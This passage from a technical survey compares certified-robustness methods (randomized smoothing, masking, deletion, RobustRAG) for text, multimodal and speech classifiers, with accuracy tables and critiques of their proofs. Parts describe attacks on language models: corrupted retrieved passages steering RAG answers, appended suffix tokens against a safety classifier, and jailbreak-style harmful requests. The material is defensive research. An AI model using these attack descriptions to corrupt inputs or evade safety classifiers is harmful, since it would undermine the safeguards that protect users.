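| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 | 2.41 |

As K increases to 100, certified accuracy rises by almost 16 points and clean accuracy hardly changes. Above 100, both fall. At K = 1,000, nearly every correct prediction has a certificate, but the classifier makes far more mistakes.

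Ye and colleagues do not report the same CNN's clean accuracy without smoothing. Jia and colleagues' normally trained CNN had 89% clean accuracy, which suggests that smoothing lowers accuracy by about 1 point at K = 100, compared with 8 points for IBP training. Part of this difference may come from the synonym lists, because IBP certified 79.74% of reviews with Ye and colleagues' list and 74.2% in Jia and colleagues' own test.

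With BERT as the base classifier, SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. Unsmoothed BERT had 91% clean accuracy, which an attack lowered to 20.1%. Certified reviews all count as correct, so the smoothed model's clean accuracy is at least 87.35%, less than 4 points below that of unsmoothed BERT. Results were much worse on a set of Amazon reviews, where certified accuracy was 24.92% for the smoothed CNN and 14.00% for IBP.

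### Noise inside the network

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, combine smoothing with interval bounds in a method called CISS. A small convolutional encoder first turns the text into a vector. Interval bounds on this encoder give an upper limit on how far any permitted combination of synonyms can move the vector. CISS then adds Gaussian noise to the vector and classifies the noisy copies with BERT, so the intervals don't have to pass through BERT.

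The certificate holds if the smoothing radius from Cohen and colleagues, σΦ⁻¹(p), is at least as large as the limit on how far synonyms can move the vector. If that limit is 2 and σ = 1, p = 0.99 gives a large enough radius, 2.33, but p = 0.95 gives 1.64 and the certificate fails. Training penalizes the amount by which the movement exceeds the radius, plus a safety margin, which pushes the encoder to place synonyms close together.

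Zhao and colleagues argue that SAFER loses accuracy because its chains connect unrelated words. SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as they increased the noise to gain robustness. These figures are probably for Yelp reviews, because undefended BERT reaches only 91% to 92% on IMDB, and SAFER's certified accuracy on Yelp is 80.63%, just below 82%.

The CISS paper plots clean accuracy against certified accuracy without listing the values, but clean accuracy must be at least as high as accuracy under attack, which was 91.72% on Yelp and 78.29% on IMDB. If clean accuracy on Yelp was 96% without CISS, then CISS lowered it by at most about 4 points. On IMDB, the loss could be as large as about 14 points.

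The certified accuracies in the two papers are not directly comparable because the groups used different synonym lists. Ye and colleagues report 87.35% for SAFER on IMDB, while Zhao and colleagues claim the best result with 76.45% for CISS. Ye and colleagues counted words as synonyms if their vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Zhao and colleagues used what they describe as a more complicated list, from Jia and colleagues, and did not use a language model to filter out implausible replacements. With this list, SAFER certified 69.20%, about 18 points less than in its own paper.

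IBP's certified accuracy on IMDB also falls, from 79.74% in Ye and colleagues' test to 68.60% in Zhao and colleagues'. CISS is about 7 points ahead of SAFER on the harder list, but the figures of 87.35% and 76.45% can't be used to rank the methods because they are for different attackers.

*Text-CRS* (2023) extends noise inside the network to other kinds of edits, using a different noise distribution for each. It treats an edit as a change to the word vectors, their order, or both. Replacing a word with a synonym changes one vector, and reordering words changes only their positions. Inserting a word changes both, and deleting one turns its vector into padding and shifts the rest. However, the certificates cover only changes to vectors and positions up to a certain size, and one inserted word can shift every word after it. Developers of a competing method calculated that the certified radius,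 measured in edit distance, is zero for any text longer than two words.

### Masking words

SAFER and CISS both require the attacker's synonym list in advance. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, consider this unrealistic, because real attacks use longer lists, generate synonyms with a language model or misspell words. Their method, RanMASK, replaces a random selection of words with a placeholder. It certifies that the prediction stays the same however an attacker changes up to d words. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in such gaps during pretraining, so they should handle masks better than most other kinds of noise.

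A changed word can only affect the copies in which it is visible. Suppose a text has h words, of which each copy shows k. The share of copies that show none of the d changed words is

C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the worst case, every other copy that voted for the top class switches to a rival. If Δ is the share of copies that show at least one changed word, the top class keeps its majority when

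p − Δ > ½.

For a text of 100 words with 5 changed, the certificate depends heavily on the masking rate. If each copy shows 10 words, 58% of copies show none of the changed words, so Δ is 0.42 and the top class needs about 92% of the votes. If each copy shows 50 words, less than 3% of copies show none of the changed words, and the top class would need 147% of the votes. The bound then certifies nothing, even if every copy agrees. A certificate for five changes therefore requires a base classifier that almost always gives the same answer, whichever 10 of the 100 words are left unmasked.

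Zeng and colleagues improve on this bound by replacing Δ with βΔ, where β is the probability that the base classifier returns the top class on copies of the original text that show at least one of the words to be changed. Only these votes can be lost. Heavy masking is still necessary, because p − βΔ is the share of all copies that hide every changed word and vote for the top class. This share cannot exceed 1 − Δ, so certification still requires Δ to be below one half. With 5 changes in 100 words, a copy can show at most 12 words. Even with a single change, it must show fewer than half the words.

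β is also hard to know, because it depends on which words the attacker chooses. *MaskPure* (2024), which proposes a related masking defence, approximates it by p. This is too optimistic when the attacker targets the words that support the top class most strongly, because the copies that show them vote for that class more often than average. With p = 0.9 and Δ = 0.42, setting β to 0.9 leaves 0.52 and the certificate holds. With β at its highest possible value of 1, only 0.48 remains and it fails.

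Zeng and colleagues report that RanMASK certifies more than half of AG News texts against changes to any five words, and more than half of SST-2 texts against changes to any two. *MaskPure* reports that RanMASK's accuracy on AG News was 96.2% at 40% masking, 94.5% at 70%, and 91.1% at 90%, a total drop of about 5 points.

The certified numbers of changes in the same list rise from one word at 40% masking to five at 90%, but they may be unreliable. At 40% masking, a changed word is visible in 60% of copies, which is more than half, so the condition above cannot certify even one change. At 90% masking, the condition can certify five changes for a typical AG News item of 38 words, but only if the vote is almost unanimous.

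*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) compared RanMASK with defences that offer no certificates and found that RanMASK lost more accuracy on AG News. *RobustMask* (2025) extended the masking certificate to models that rank search results.

### Deleting words

Masking keeps every word in its place, so its certificate covers only substitutions, as do those from interval bounds. *CERT-ED*, by Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), deletes words instead. (This is not the Huang group that certified typos with IBP.) It adapts a malware detection method that handled only two classes. Each copy of the text drops each word independently with probability p_del and closes the gaps.

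Once the noise has deleted every word that differs between an original text and its edited version, the two are identical. This lets the certificate cover insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, although the noise itself consists only of deletions. The worst case is r substitutions. With probability p_delʳ, the noise removes all the changed words, so each class's probability can change by at most 1 − p_delʳ. If g is the top class's lead over the runner-up, the prediction cannot change as long as

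p_delʳ ≥ 1 − g/2.

The certified radius is the largest whole number r that satisfies this inequality. With a deletion rate of 90% and a lead of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.55. Since 0.9⁵ is 0.59 and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, the radius is 5. At a deletion rate of 50%, the same lead gives a radius of 0.

Even with a unanimous vote, the certified radius is only 1 at a deletion rate of 50%, 3 at 80%, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%. As with masking, a large radius requires copies that contain only a small fraction of the text.

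Huang and colleagues compared an ordinary RoBERTa with CERT-ED, their method, which fine-tunes RoBERTa on texts with randomly deleted words. They used 1,000 randomly shortened copies of a text for each prediction and another 4,000 for its certificate, which holds with 95% confidence. On AG News, at a deletion rate of 80%, clean accuracy fell from 94.84% to 93.33%. On SatNews, a set of satirical and genuine news articles, it fell from 94.22% to 92.07%, with a median certified radius of 8 words. RanMASK, which masks words instead of deleting them, was slightly more accurate than CERT-ED on AG News (93.91%) and less accurate on SatNews (90.10%). Huang and colleagues suggest that masking preserves the length of a short text, which carries useful information, while the many masks in a long text may make the model less accurate.

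The same four researchers later developed two methods that adjust the deletion rate to the length of the text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) compares these with the earlier fixed-rate methods, using RoBERTa for all models. The datasets are Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, IMDB reviews, spam and genuine emails from SpamAssassin, and LUN, a collection of reliable and unreliable news. The fixed-rate methods mask or delete 90% of words, and AdaptDel deletes at least 90%. The table shows clean accuracy in per cent.

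| Data | Average words | No smoothing | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 134 | 69.25 | 57.15 | 58.57 | 56.98 | 56.22 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.48 | 86.87 | 88.26 | 87.99 | 88.06 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.02 | 97.65 | 97.81 | 97.73 | 96.93 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.16 | 97.91 | 98.20 | 97.88 | 95.09 |

Huang and colleagues report that their new methods, AdaptDel and AdaptDel+, lose 0–2% in clean accuracy, but this is relative to RanMASK and CERT-ED. Compared with the unsmoothed RoBERTa, AdaptDel loses 12.3 points on Yelp, 5.5 on IMDB, 0.3 on SpamAssassin and 1.3 on LUN. AdaptDel+ loses 13.0, 5.4, 1.1 and 4.1 points on the same datasets. On LUN, AdaptDel+ is 3.1 points below CERT-ED, which is outside the reported range.

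The accuracy loss depends more on the task than on the method. IMDB reviews and SpamAssassin emails have almost the same average length, yet CERT-ED loses 5.2 points on IMDB and only 0.2 on SpamAssassin, or five of 2,378 emails. Huang and colleagues note that a single word such as "not" can decide the sentiment of a review, whereas a spam email probably contains many clues, any of which is enough to identify it. Yelp is harder still because the model has to tell neighbouring ratings apart, and the few words that remain may show that a review is positive without showing whether it deserves four stars or five.

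CERT-ED's 88.26% accuracy on IMDB is about 7 points above the 81% that Jia and colleagues reached with IBP training, and CERT-ED loses less accuracy relative to its own baseline. But its median certified radius on IMDB is only 2 words, while the IBP certificate allows every word to be replaced with a synonym. Attacks that replace many words can therefore still succeed against CERT-ED. When Huang and colleagues ran TextFooler, an attack that substitutes similar words, on 200 IMDB reviews, CERT-ED's accuracy fell from 88% to 53% and AdaptDel's from 86% to 48.5%. An adversarially trained version of the model without certificates fell from 94% to 10%.

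### Text length and the deletion rate

For a fixed deletion rate and lead, the certified radius does not depend on the length of the text, because the noise is as likely to delete all of five edited words from a 100-word text as from a 600-word one. But more evidence survives the noise in a longer text. Suppose 1 word in 20 reveals whether a review is positive. A 100-word review has 5 such words, and at a deletion rate of 90%, a copy has a 59% chance of losing them all. A 600-word review has 30, and the chance falls to 4%. The longer review therefore gives a much clearer vote under the same noise, or can withstand more noise before its vote becomes unclear.

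AdaptDel uses this by keeping roughly the same number of words from every long text (23 for IMDB at the setting in the table). A review of average length loses 90% of its words, as it does with CERT-ED, but one of 600 words loses 96%. The highest possible radius for the longer review would rise from 6 to 17 if its deletion rate stayed the same whatever the attacker did, but inserting or deleting words changes the length of the text and therefore the rate. AdaptDel accounts for this in the certificate by computing the worst case for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

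Short texts limit the method. Keeping 23 words of a 30-word review would mean deleting less than a quarter of it, which is too little to certify any radius above zero. Huang and colleagues therefore set a minimum deletion rate, though they acknowledge that this may reduce accuracy.

They also divided each test set into quarters by length and compared certified accuracy within them. On Yelp, the adaptive methods were at most moderately better than the fixed-rate ones in the two shortest quarters and much better in the longest. On IMDB, results were mixed in the first three quarters, but the adaptive methods were clearly better in the last, which contains more than half of the variation in length. On SpamAssassin, AdaptDel+ gave stronger certificates at every length. On LUN, it did worse than the other methods on the shortest articles and improved as length increased.

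These comparisons count how many altered texts a certificate covers rather than how many edits it allows. A long text has more places to edit, so the same radius covers more altered versions of it. This difference is small compared with the effect of certifying one more edit, which multiplies the number of versions by at least the vocabulary size. The results for the quarters therefore support the idea that long texts tolerate more deletion, but they measure only certified accuracy, not the loss of clean accuracy at each length.

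Instead of using a formula to set the deletion rate, AdaptDel+ searches, for each range of text lengths, for the number of remaining words that gives the largest certified radius while keeping certified accuracy above a threshold. The threshold was 75% for every dataset except Yelp, where it was 40%. RoBERTa classifies 99% of LUN articles correctly, so a 75% threshold does little to protect clean accuracy on that dataset, which probably explains much of the 4-point loss. In return, the mean certified radius more than doubled, from 4.94 words with CERT-ED to 10.69.

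Huang and colleagues also varied AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, followed by the mean certified radius, measured in words.

| Minimum deletion rate | Yelp | IMDB | SpamAssassin | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.89 (0.16) | 94.64 (0.34) | 98.15 (0.53) | 99.32 (0.53) |
| 70% | 65.33 (0.41) | 91.29 (1.01) | 97.98 (1.61) | 99.10 (1.55) |
| 90% | 56.98 (0.99) | 87.99 (2.86) | 97.73 (6.25) | 97.88 (5.65) |
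| 95% | 48.40 (1.41) | 85.25 (4.26) | 97.69 (11.58) | 96.19 (9.64) |

At a minimum deletion rate of 50%, the smoothed model is more accurate than the unsmoothed one on every dataset except Yelp. Training on incomplete texts and averaging 1,000 predictions may both help. Deleting words therefore doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, but the certificates at this rate are nearly useless, with a mean radius of about half a word or less. At a minimum rate of 95%, the mean radius on SpamAssassin is 11.58 words, and clean accuracy is 0.3 points lower than without smoothing. On Yelp, the mean radius is only 1.41 words, and clean accuracy is almost 21 points lower.

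## Do large language models make certification cheaper?

A smoothed text classifier loses accuracy when its base classifier misclassifies the noisy copies. Large language models are trained on far more text than BERT or RoBERTa, so they may recognise the right class from fewer words. They can also generate text, so they could fill in missing words before classifying. Either ability would give the correct class more votes, which improves both clean accuracy and certified radii. But a masking certificate still requires copies that hide more than half of the words, however good the model is.

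### Filling in masked words

In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested both ideas on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model built on Meta's LLaMA. Their method, SelfDenoise, masks random words as RanMASK does, then prompts Alpaca to fill the gaps and classify the completed text. They gave Alpaca instructions and a few examples but did not fine-tune it. The table shows clean accuracy in per cent on 200 texts per dataset, with a noise rate of 5%.

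| Data | No smoothing | SAFER | RanMASK | SelfDenoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 90.0 |
| AG News | 85.0 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 84.0 |

RanMASK lowered Alpaca's accuracy by 5 points on SST-2 and 3 on AG News, although it masked only 5% of the words. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa lost 1.5 points on AG News with 80% of the words deleted. Alpaca had not been trained on noisy text, so training on the noise seems to matter more than model size. RoBERTa was also about 10 points more accurate than Alpaca without any noise.

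Filling the gaps removed most of the accuracy loss. SelfDenoise's accuracy was 1 point higher than unsmoothed Alpaca's on SST-2 and 1 point lower on AG News, a difference of two texts each.

However, these accuracies were measured at 5% masking, which is too low to certify anything. A changed word stays visible in 95% of the copies, so no certificate can cover a single change. For their certificates, Zhang and colleagues chose a separate masking rate for each share of changed words between 1% and 10%. On AG News, the best rate for SelfDenoise was 50% when up to 2% of words could change, and 70% to 90% above that. A typical AG News item has 38 words, so 2% is less than one word and the certificate covers no change. They report no clean accuracy at the higher rates, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost with the useful certificates.

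At 70% masking or more, SelfDenoise also deletes the masks instead of filling them in. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, explain that guesses based on so few words can change the meaning of a sentence. With 5% of words changed on AG News, SelfDenoise certified 26.3% more texts than RanMASK in relative terms. Both used 80% masking, so the gain came from deleting the masks, which Alpaca had probably never been trained to handle. LLMs therefore helped with certification here without restoring any words.

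Restoration does seem to work at moderate masking rates. Ji and colleagues gave 50 harmful requests to Vicuna, another model built on LLaMA, to test whether smoothing would help it refuse them. With 30% of the words masked, Vicuna replied that it could not understand 8% to 14% of the requests, but it never did so once it had filled in the masks. These tests measured resistance to particular attacks and produced no certificates.

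A masking certificate remains valid when a model fills in the masked words, provided that the model sees only the masked copy. If the mask hides every changed word, the original and altered texts give the same masked copy, and the same model fills it in the same way. The filling step is therefore part of the base classifier, and the certificate still covers replacing up to a given number of words with any others. However, SelfDenoise uses the same approximation of β as MaskPure, and this approximation can be too optimistic.

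### Synonyms and clustering

Asking an LLM to complete every copy is slow. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, avoid this with a four-step method:

1. An LLM ranks the words of a text by importance, and CluCERT keeps a fixed number of them.
2. CluCERT picks random words in this shortened text and replaces them with synonyms from a dictionary or words with similar vectors.
3. It compares the meanings of the copies with BERT, keeps the largest cluster of similar ones and discards the rest.
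4. The LLM classifies the remaining copies, and the most frequent class wins.

Wang and colleagues report that CluCERT, with ChatGPT-3.5 as the base classifier, had an average certified radius of 3.51 words on AG News, compared with 3.38 without clustering, 3.08 for SelfDenoise and 2.78 for RanMASK. On SST-2, the average was 1.58 words for CluCERT and 1.24 for RanMASK. They measured clean accuracy on a different model, Vicuna, where CluCERT reached 84.3% on AG News and 91.0% on SST-2. They give no accuracy for Vicuna without smoothing, so these results do not show how much CluCERT lowers accuracy.

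CluCERT's radii also need checking, because the proof does not fit the method. The proof assumes that the original and altered texts produce identical copies if the noise replaces every changed word. This holds when an LLM guesses the missing words from the rest of the sentence, but CluCERT replaces words with their synonyms. If an attacker changes "good" to "fine", the original text may produce copies with "great" and the altered text copies with "acceptable". Unlike SAFER, CluCERT does not calculate how much the two sets of synonyms overlap.

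Filtering the copies by clustering adds another gap. Suppose 300 of 1,000 copies keep a changed word, so the certificate allows for 30% of the votes to switch. If the filter discards 300 of the other copies, the changed word appears in 300 of the remaining 700, or 43%. The attacker's changes may also alter which copies the filter keeps. A filter would be safe if it evaluated each copy separately, using only words that the noise left in place, and if every discarded copy counted as a vote against the top class. Wang and colleagues prove that clustering increases the radius, but they assume that it shifts votes towards the top class and don't account for an attacker's influence on the filter.

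Even with a sound proof, the certificate would cover only changes to the shortened text. An attacker edits the full text, where one new word could change the LLM's ranking and, as a result, several of the words CluCERT keeps. CluCERT's radii are therefore better read as measures of stability under synonym noise than as certificates for the original text.

Wang and colleagues also applied CluCERT to GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and reported an average radius of 1.16 words. A certificate against arbitrary word changes would be undesirable for these problems, because replacing "five" with "seven" should usually change the answer.

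### Text combined with images

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify a model that reads text and images together. Their base classifier, LLaVA-Guard, labels each text-image pair safe or unsafe. They replace tokens (words or parts of words) with random ones from the vocabulary, add Gaussian noise to the image and then partly remove the noise with a denoiser. Changes to the text and changes to the image reduce the same vote, so separate certificates would not cover an attacker who changes both. Delattre and colleagues therefore calculate the worst case for the two together.

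They compared adding noise to the whole text with adding it only to a suffix, the end region where an attacker may append tokens. The table shows smoothed accuracy in per cent, without image noise, for different probabilities of replacing each token.

| Text noise covers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 100 | 75.71 | 32.38 | 3.81 |
| Suffix only | 100 | 100 | 94.85 | 88.84 |

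LLaVA-Guard's baseline is 100% because Delattre and colleagues kept only memes that it had already labelled unsafe. Each meme's text and image looked safe alone. The figures therefore show how often the smoothed model repeats the original model's answer, rather than how accurate either model is. Smoothing cannot correct any errors on such a set, and a classifier that labelled everything unsafe would also score 100%.

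The set contains no safe pairs either, so it cannot be used to measure false alarms. These are a concern because a pair counts as unsafe if the smoothed probability of that label exceeds only 0.0046%, and four unsafe votes among 10,000 copies are enough to establish this with 99% confidence. Delattre and colleagues checked that Gaussian noise alone does not trigger the unsafe label, but they report no error rate for harmless pairs with noisy text.

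If the unsafe meaning depends on a few words, whole-text noise can easily remove it, which would explain the large losses. For example, if the meaning needs four specific tokens, the probability that the noise leaves all four unchanged is 0.9⁴, or 66%, at a replacement rate of 0.1, 32% at 0.25 and 6% at 0.5. A stronger model cannot reliably recover a meaning that the noise has removed.

Noise in the suffix leaves the original prompt intact, so the model only has to ignore some random tokens after it. But the certificate then covers only appended text, not changes to the prompt's words. It applies to an attacker who can add text but not edit the prompt. If the attacker can do both, the accuracy of the suffix version is irrelevant.

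Certificates also cover more tokens when changes are limited to appending text. On about 100 pairs where at least one method certified a change, the combined certificate covered an average of 3.07 appended tokens, compared with 0.33 tokens for replacements anywhere in the text.

Image noise alone, at σ = 1, lowered accuracy to 88.57% in the whole-text test and 91.85% in the suffix test. The two tests should give the same result without text noise, so they probably used different pairs. This may also explain small differences between the rows of the table.

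### Answers based on retrieved passages

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives an LLM passages from a search engine or database to use in its answer. An attacker who controls one of these passages can write anything in it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which limits the damage without random noise. The LLM answers from each passage separately, and RobustRAG then combines the answers.

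For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG counts the answer from each passage as a vote. If nine untouched passages give six votes to one option and three to another, a corrupted tenth passage can raise the second option only to four, so it cannot change the winner. For short answers, RobustRAG counts keywords instead, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" should support the same answer. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers and prompts the LLM to write a final answer from them.

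The table gives results for Meta's Llama 2 with ten passages, one of which the attacker controls. All figures are percentages of 100 questions, and the short-answer results use keyword counting.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, clean | RobustRAG, clean | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57 | 56 | 31 |

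The clean results differ by 3 points or less, well within the margin of error for 100 questions. The largest loss in question answering was 7 points, when the model Mistral used an alternative method that combines the probabilities of each next word. Giving Mistral three passages at a time eliminated this loss but weakened the certificates.

RobustRAG loses so little accuracy because several passages often contain the same answer and the attacker can corrupt only some of them. The attacker also cannot change the question. A certificate is impossible if only one passage has the answer and the attacker can push it out of the results. Xiang and colleagues need clean passages and the correct answer to compute a certificate, so they can measure robustness on a test set, but a user cannot get a certificate for a live answer whose passages may already be corrupt.

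Using a more capable LLM does not remove the need to separate the passages. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models on 700 questions, without computing certificates. With clean passages, all five answered at least 98.6% correctly, although their accuracy without retrieval ranged from 42.3% to 86.7%. When the passages contained false facts, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 50.4%. One model was slightly more accurate than another without retrieval but up to 45 points less robust to corrupted passages.

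*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also weights each passage using signals such as its search rank. It claims provable robustness and high accuracy on clean inputs, but under assumptions about the attack and the passages.

### Open-ended text and the number of queries

None of these methods certifies open-ended generation the way smoothing certifies a class. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so many altered copies of an input can get the same label, and a majority vote works. Two good summaries of a text may share hardly any sentences, and changing one word can alter everything the model writes after it. LLaVA-Guard certifies a label rather than a chatbot's reply, and CluCERT's tests on mathematical problems compare only the final number.

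The biographies that Xiang and colleagues generated are a partial exception. Their certificate gives a lower limit on the score, from 0 to 100, that another LLM would give the text. With Llama 2, one version of RobustRAG lowered the average score on clean passages from 71.8 to 70.6 and had a certified score of 38.8. The certified score is an estimate. When an attack could lead to too many different biographies to score them all, they scored a random 100 and took the lowest score, but one of the others might have scored lower. Even an exact limit would depend on the judging model and would not guarantee that every statement is true.

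Certification also takes many more queries than an ordinary prediction. SelfDenoise uses 500 copies per text, or up to 1,000 queries when Alpaca both completes and classifies each copy. CluCERT creates 1,000 copies per text, so a test on 2,000 texts can require two million classifications. CluCERT's synonym replacement makes the process about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, but the LLM still has to classify the copies that remain.

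Delattre and colleagues used 10,000 copies per pair, which took about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics processor. A faster version took 44 seconds but reduced the average certified image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the text budget from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens. RobustRAG needs much less computation to run because it uses only one short query per passage and a way to combine the answers. It took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG, although computing its certificates takes additional queries.

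## What does certification cost speech and sound models?

The accuracy losses measured so far for certified audio models are mostly small, but the certificates also mostly cover small changes. Most of these certificates come from randomized smoothing. A recording is a list of numbers, so researchers can add Gaussian noise to it directly, as they do with pixels, without choosing a synonym list or a deletion rate. However, a recording goes through several processing steps before a model classifies it, and what a certificate guarantees depends on the step at which the noise is added.

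### From waveform to features

A microphone produces a waveform, a series of air pressure readings, often 16,000 per second. A typical pipeline crops or pads the waveform to a fixed length and multiplies it by a gain, a single number chosen to bring all recordings to the same level. Level is usually measured by the root mean square (RMS) amplitude, the square root of the average squared reading. The pipeline then cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows, measures the energy of each window in several dozen frequency bands and takes logarithms. The results are called log-mel features because the bands are spaced on the mel scale, which roughly matches human hearing. A convolutional network can process the grid of features much like an image.

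*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of adding noise to this pipeline. Adding noise to the waveform certifies all waveforms within an ℓ2 distance R of the input. Adding it to the log-mel features certifies all feature grids within some distance, which is a different set. The third method adds noise to the waveform and then clips or rescales the result. Its certificate also covers waveforms within some distance of the input, but it applies to a classifier that includes the extra step.

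A certificate for a model's audio features does not guarantee robustness to small changes in the sound itself. Suppose the features are the logarithms of the energy in each frequency band, and a quiet band has energy 0.0001 while a loud band has energy 1. A faint hiss that adds 0.0001 to each band raises the quiet band's feature by 0.69 and the loud band's by only 0.0001. A certificate that covers feature changes within a radius of 0.1 would exclude this hiss but allow the loud band's energy to rise by 10%. An attacker who plays a sound near the microphone can easily move the features outside that radius with a change that nobody would notice.

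### Expressing a radius in decibels

A radius in waveform units means little unless the level of the recording is known. Doubling the gain doubles the signal, so the same radius then covers a change half as large relative to it. Park and colleagues therefore convert each radius R into a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖ / R),

where ‖x‖ is the ℓ2 length of the waveform. The unit is the decibel (dB), and every 20 dB corresponds to a factor of ten in amplitude. A higher SNR means a smaller change, so a certificate is stronger when its SNR is lower.

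According to *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021), people typically find it hard to hear noise at an SNR above 20 to 25 dB. To cover every change a listener would probably miss, a certificate would have to hold at SNRs down to about 25 dB, where the change has about one-eighteenth of the signal's amplitude.

### Keywords and environmental sounds

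Park and colleagues used Speech Commands (one-second clips of spoken words in 12 classes) and ESC-50 (five-second clips of environmental sounds). They scaled all clips to the same RMS amplitude, trained a small convolutional network on waveforms with mild Gaussian noise, and certified each clip with 10,000 noisy copies. The table shows the percentage of clips that the smoothed network classified correctly with a certified radius above zero, and the median SNR of the certificates.

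| σ | Median radius | Speech Commands, correct | Speech Commands, SNR (dB) | ESC-50, correct | ESC-50, SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.008 | 92.25 | 83.98 | 68.70 | 90.97 |
| 0.005 | 0.016 | 92.55 | 77.96 | 68.53 | 84.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 92.65 | 71.94 | 68.17 | 78.93 |
| 0.02 | 0.064 | 92.10 | 65.92 | 65.53 | 72.91 |

Raising the noise eightfold hardly affected accuracy on Speech Commands. On ESC-50, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, about the size of the reported uncertainty in each figure. Park and colleagues don't report the network's accuracy without smoothing, so how much accuracy the same network loses to smoothing is unknown for both datasets. The results at σ = 0.0025 are only a rough substitute for that baseline, because training on noisy clips may already have changed the network's accuracy.

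The median radius is 3.2σ in every row, the highest value that 10,000 noisy copies allow. If all copies agree, the lower confidence limit on the top class's probability is 0.001^(1/10,000), or 0.9993, and Φ⁻¹(0.9993) is about 3.2. The noise was therefore too weak to change any of the 10,000 classifications at the median, so the small loss of accuracy is unsurprising.

The certificates are correspondingly weak. At 66 dB, the strongest level in the table, the certified change is about 1/2,000 of the signal's amplitude, and at 91 dB it is about 1/35,000. To reach 25 dB, even the change certified at 66 dB would have to be more than 100 times as large.

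The two datasets have the same median radii, but the SNR is 7 dB higher on ESC-50. Park and colleagues attribute this to different waveform energies. Their SNR figures imply an RMS amplitude of 1 for both datasets, so the whole difference comes from clip length. An ESC-50 clip has five times as many readings, which makes ‖x‖ larger by a factor of √5, or 7 dB.

Length also explains why audio needs so much noise for a useful certificate. Gaussian noise changes every reading, so its L2 norm over n readings is about σ√n. A one-second clip has 16,000 readings, so this is 126σ, or 40 times the highest possible radius of 3.2σ. The certified change is therefore always at least 32 dB quieter than the noise. To certify a change 25 dB quieter than the speech in Speech Commands, σ would have to be about 2.2, which is more than twice the RMS amplitude of the speech. Park and colleagues stopped at less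 than a hundredth of this, so their results do not show how much accuracy a model would lose with such a certificate.

Adding the noise to log-mel features instead gave an accuracy of 68.42% on ESC-50 at σ = 0.02, compared with 65.53% for the waveform, and 91.59% on Speech Commands, compared with 92.10%. These differences do not show which method loses less accuracy for the same robustness, because σ = 0.02 is not comparable between the two spaces and the certificates cover different changes.

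Clipping, which replaces every reading above 1 with 1 and every reading below −1 with −1, had a much larger effect. When Park and colleagues clipped the noisy copies at σ = 0.0025, the share of Speech Commands recordings with a correct, certified prediction fell from 92.25% to 80.05%. On ESC-50, it fell from 68.70% to 53.70%.

Most of this loss comes from clipping rather than smoothing. At an RMS amplitude of 1, a sound's peaks extend well beyond ±1, so clipping cuts off part of the sound. On Speech Commands, noise and clipping together changed the waveform about 272 times as much as noise alone. Multiplying by σ gives a change of about 0.68 per reading, or two-thirds of the signal's RMS amplitude. The network had probably trained on unclipped sound. Lowering the gain before clipping, or training on clipped sound, might recover much of the lost accuracy.

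Park and colleagues write in their results that clipping changes the certified set of waveforms, but their own analysis shows that the set is still the same ball and that only the classifier has changed.

### Transcribing speech

Speech recognition is harder to smooth because the model returns a sentence instead of one of a few classes. With moderately strong noise, Olivier and Raj typically got 100 different transcriptions from 100 noisy copies of a recording. A majority vote over whole sentences then has no winner, even if most differ by only a word or two.

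They solved this by voting on words with ROVER, a system that the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 to combine different speech recognisers. ROVER uses the timing of each word to align the transcriptions, then picks the most frequent word at each position. For example, if three copies give "turn the light off", "turn a light off" and "turn the lights off", no sentence has a majority, but voting on each word gives "turn the light off".

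Olivier and Raj tested DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser from 2016, and a more recent transformer on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They measured the word error rate, which is the edit distance in words between a transcription and the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text. The table shows this rate in per cent (lower is better) on unattacked recordings.

| Model and defence | No noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
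|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2, noise only | 9.7 | 27 | 63 |
| DeepSpeech2, trained on noise | – | 11 | 16 |
| DeepSpeech2, trained on noise, with ROVER | – | 9 | 12 |
| Transformer, noise only | 5.7 | 12 | 35 |
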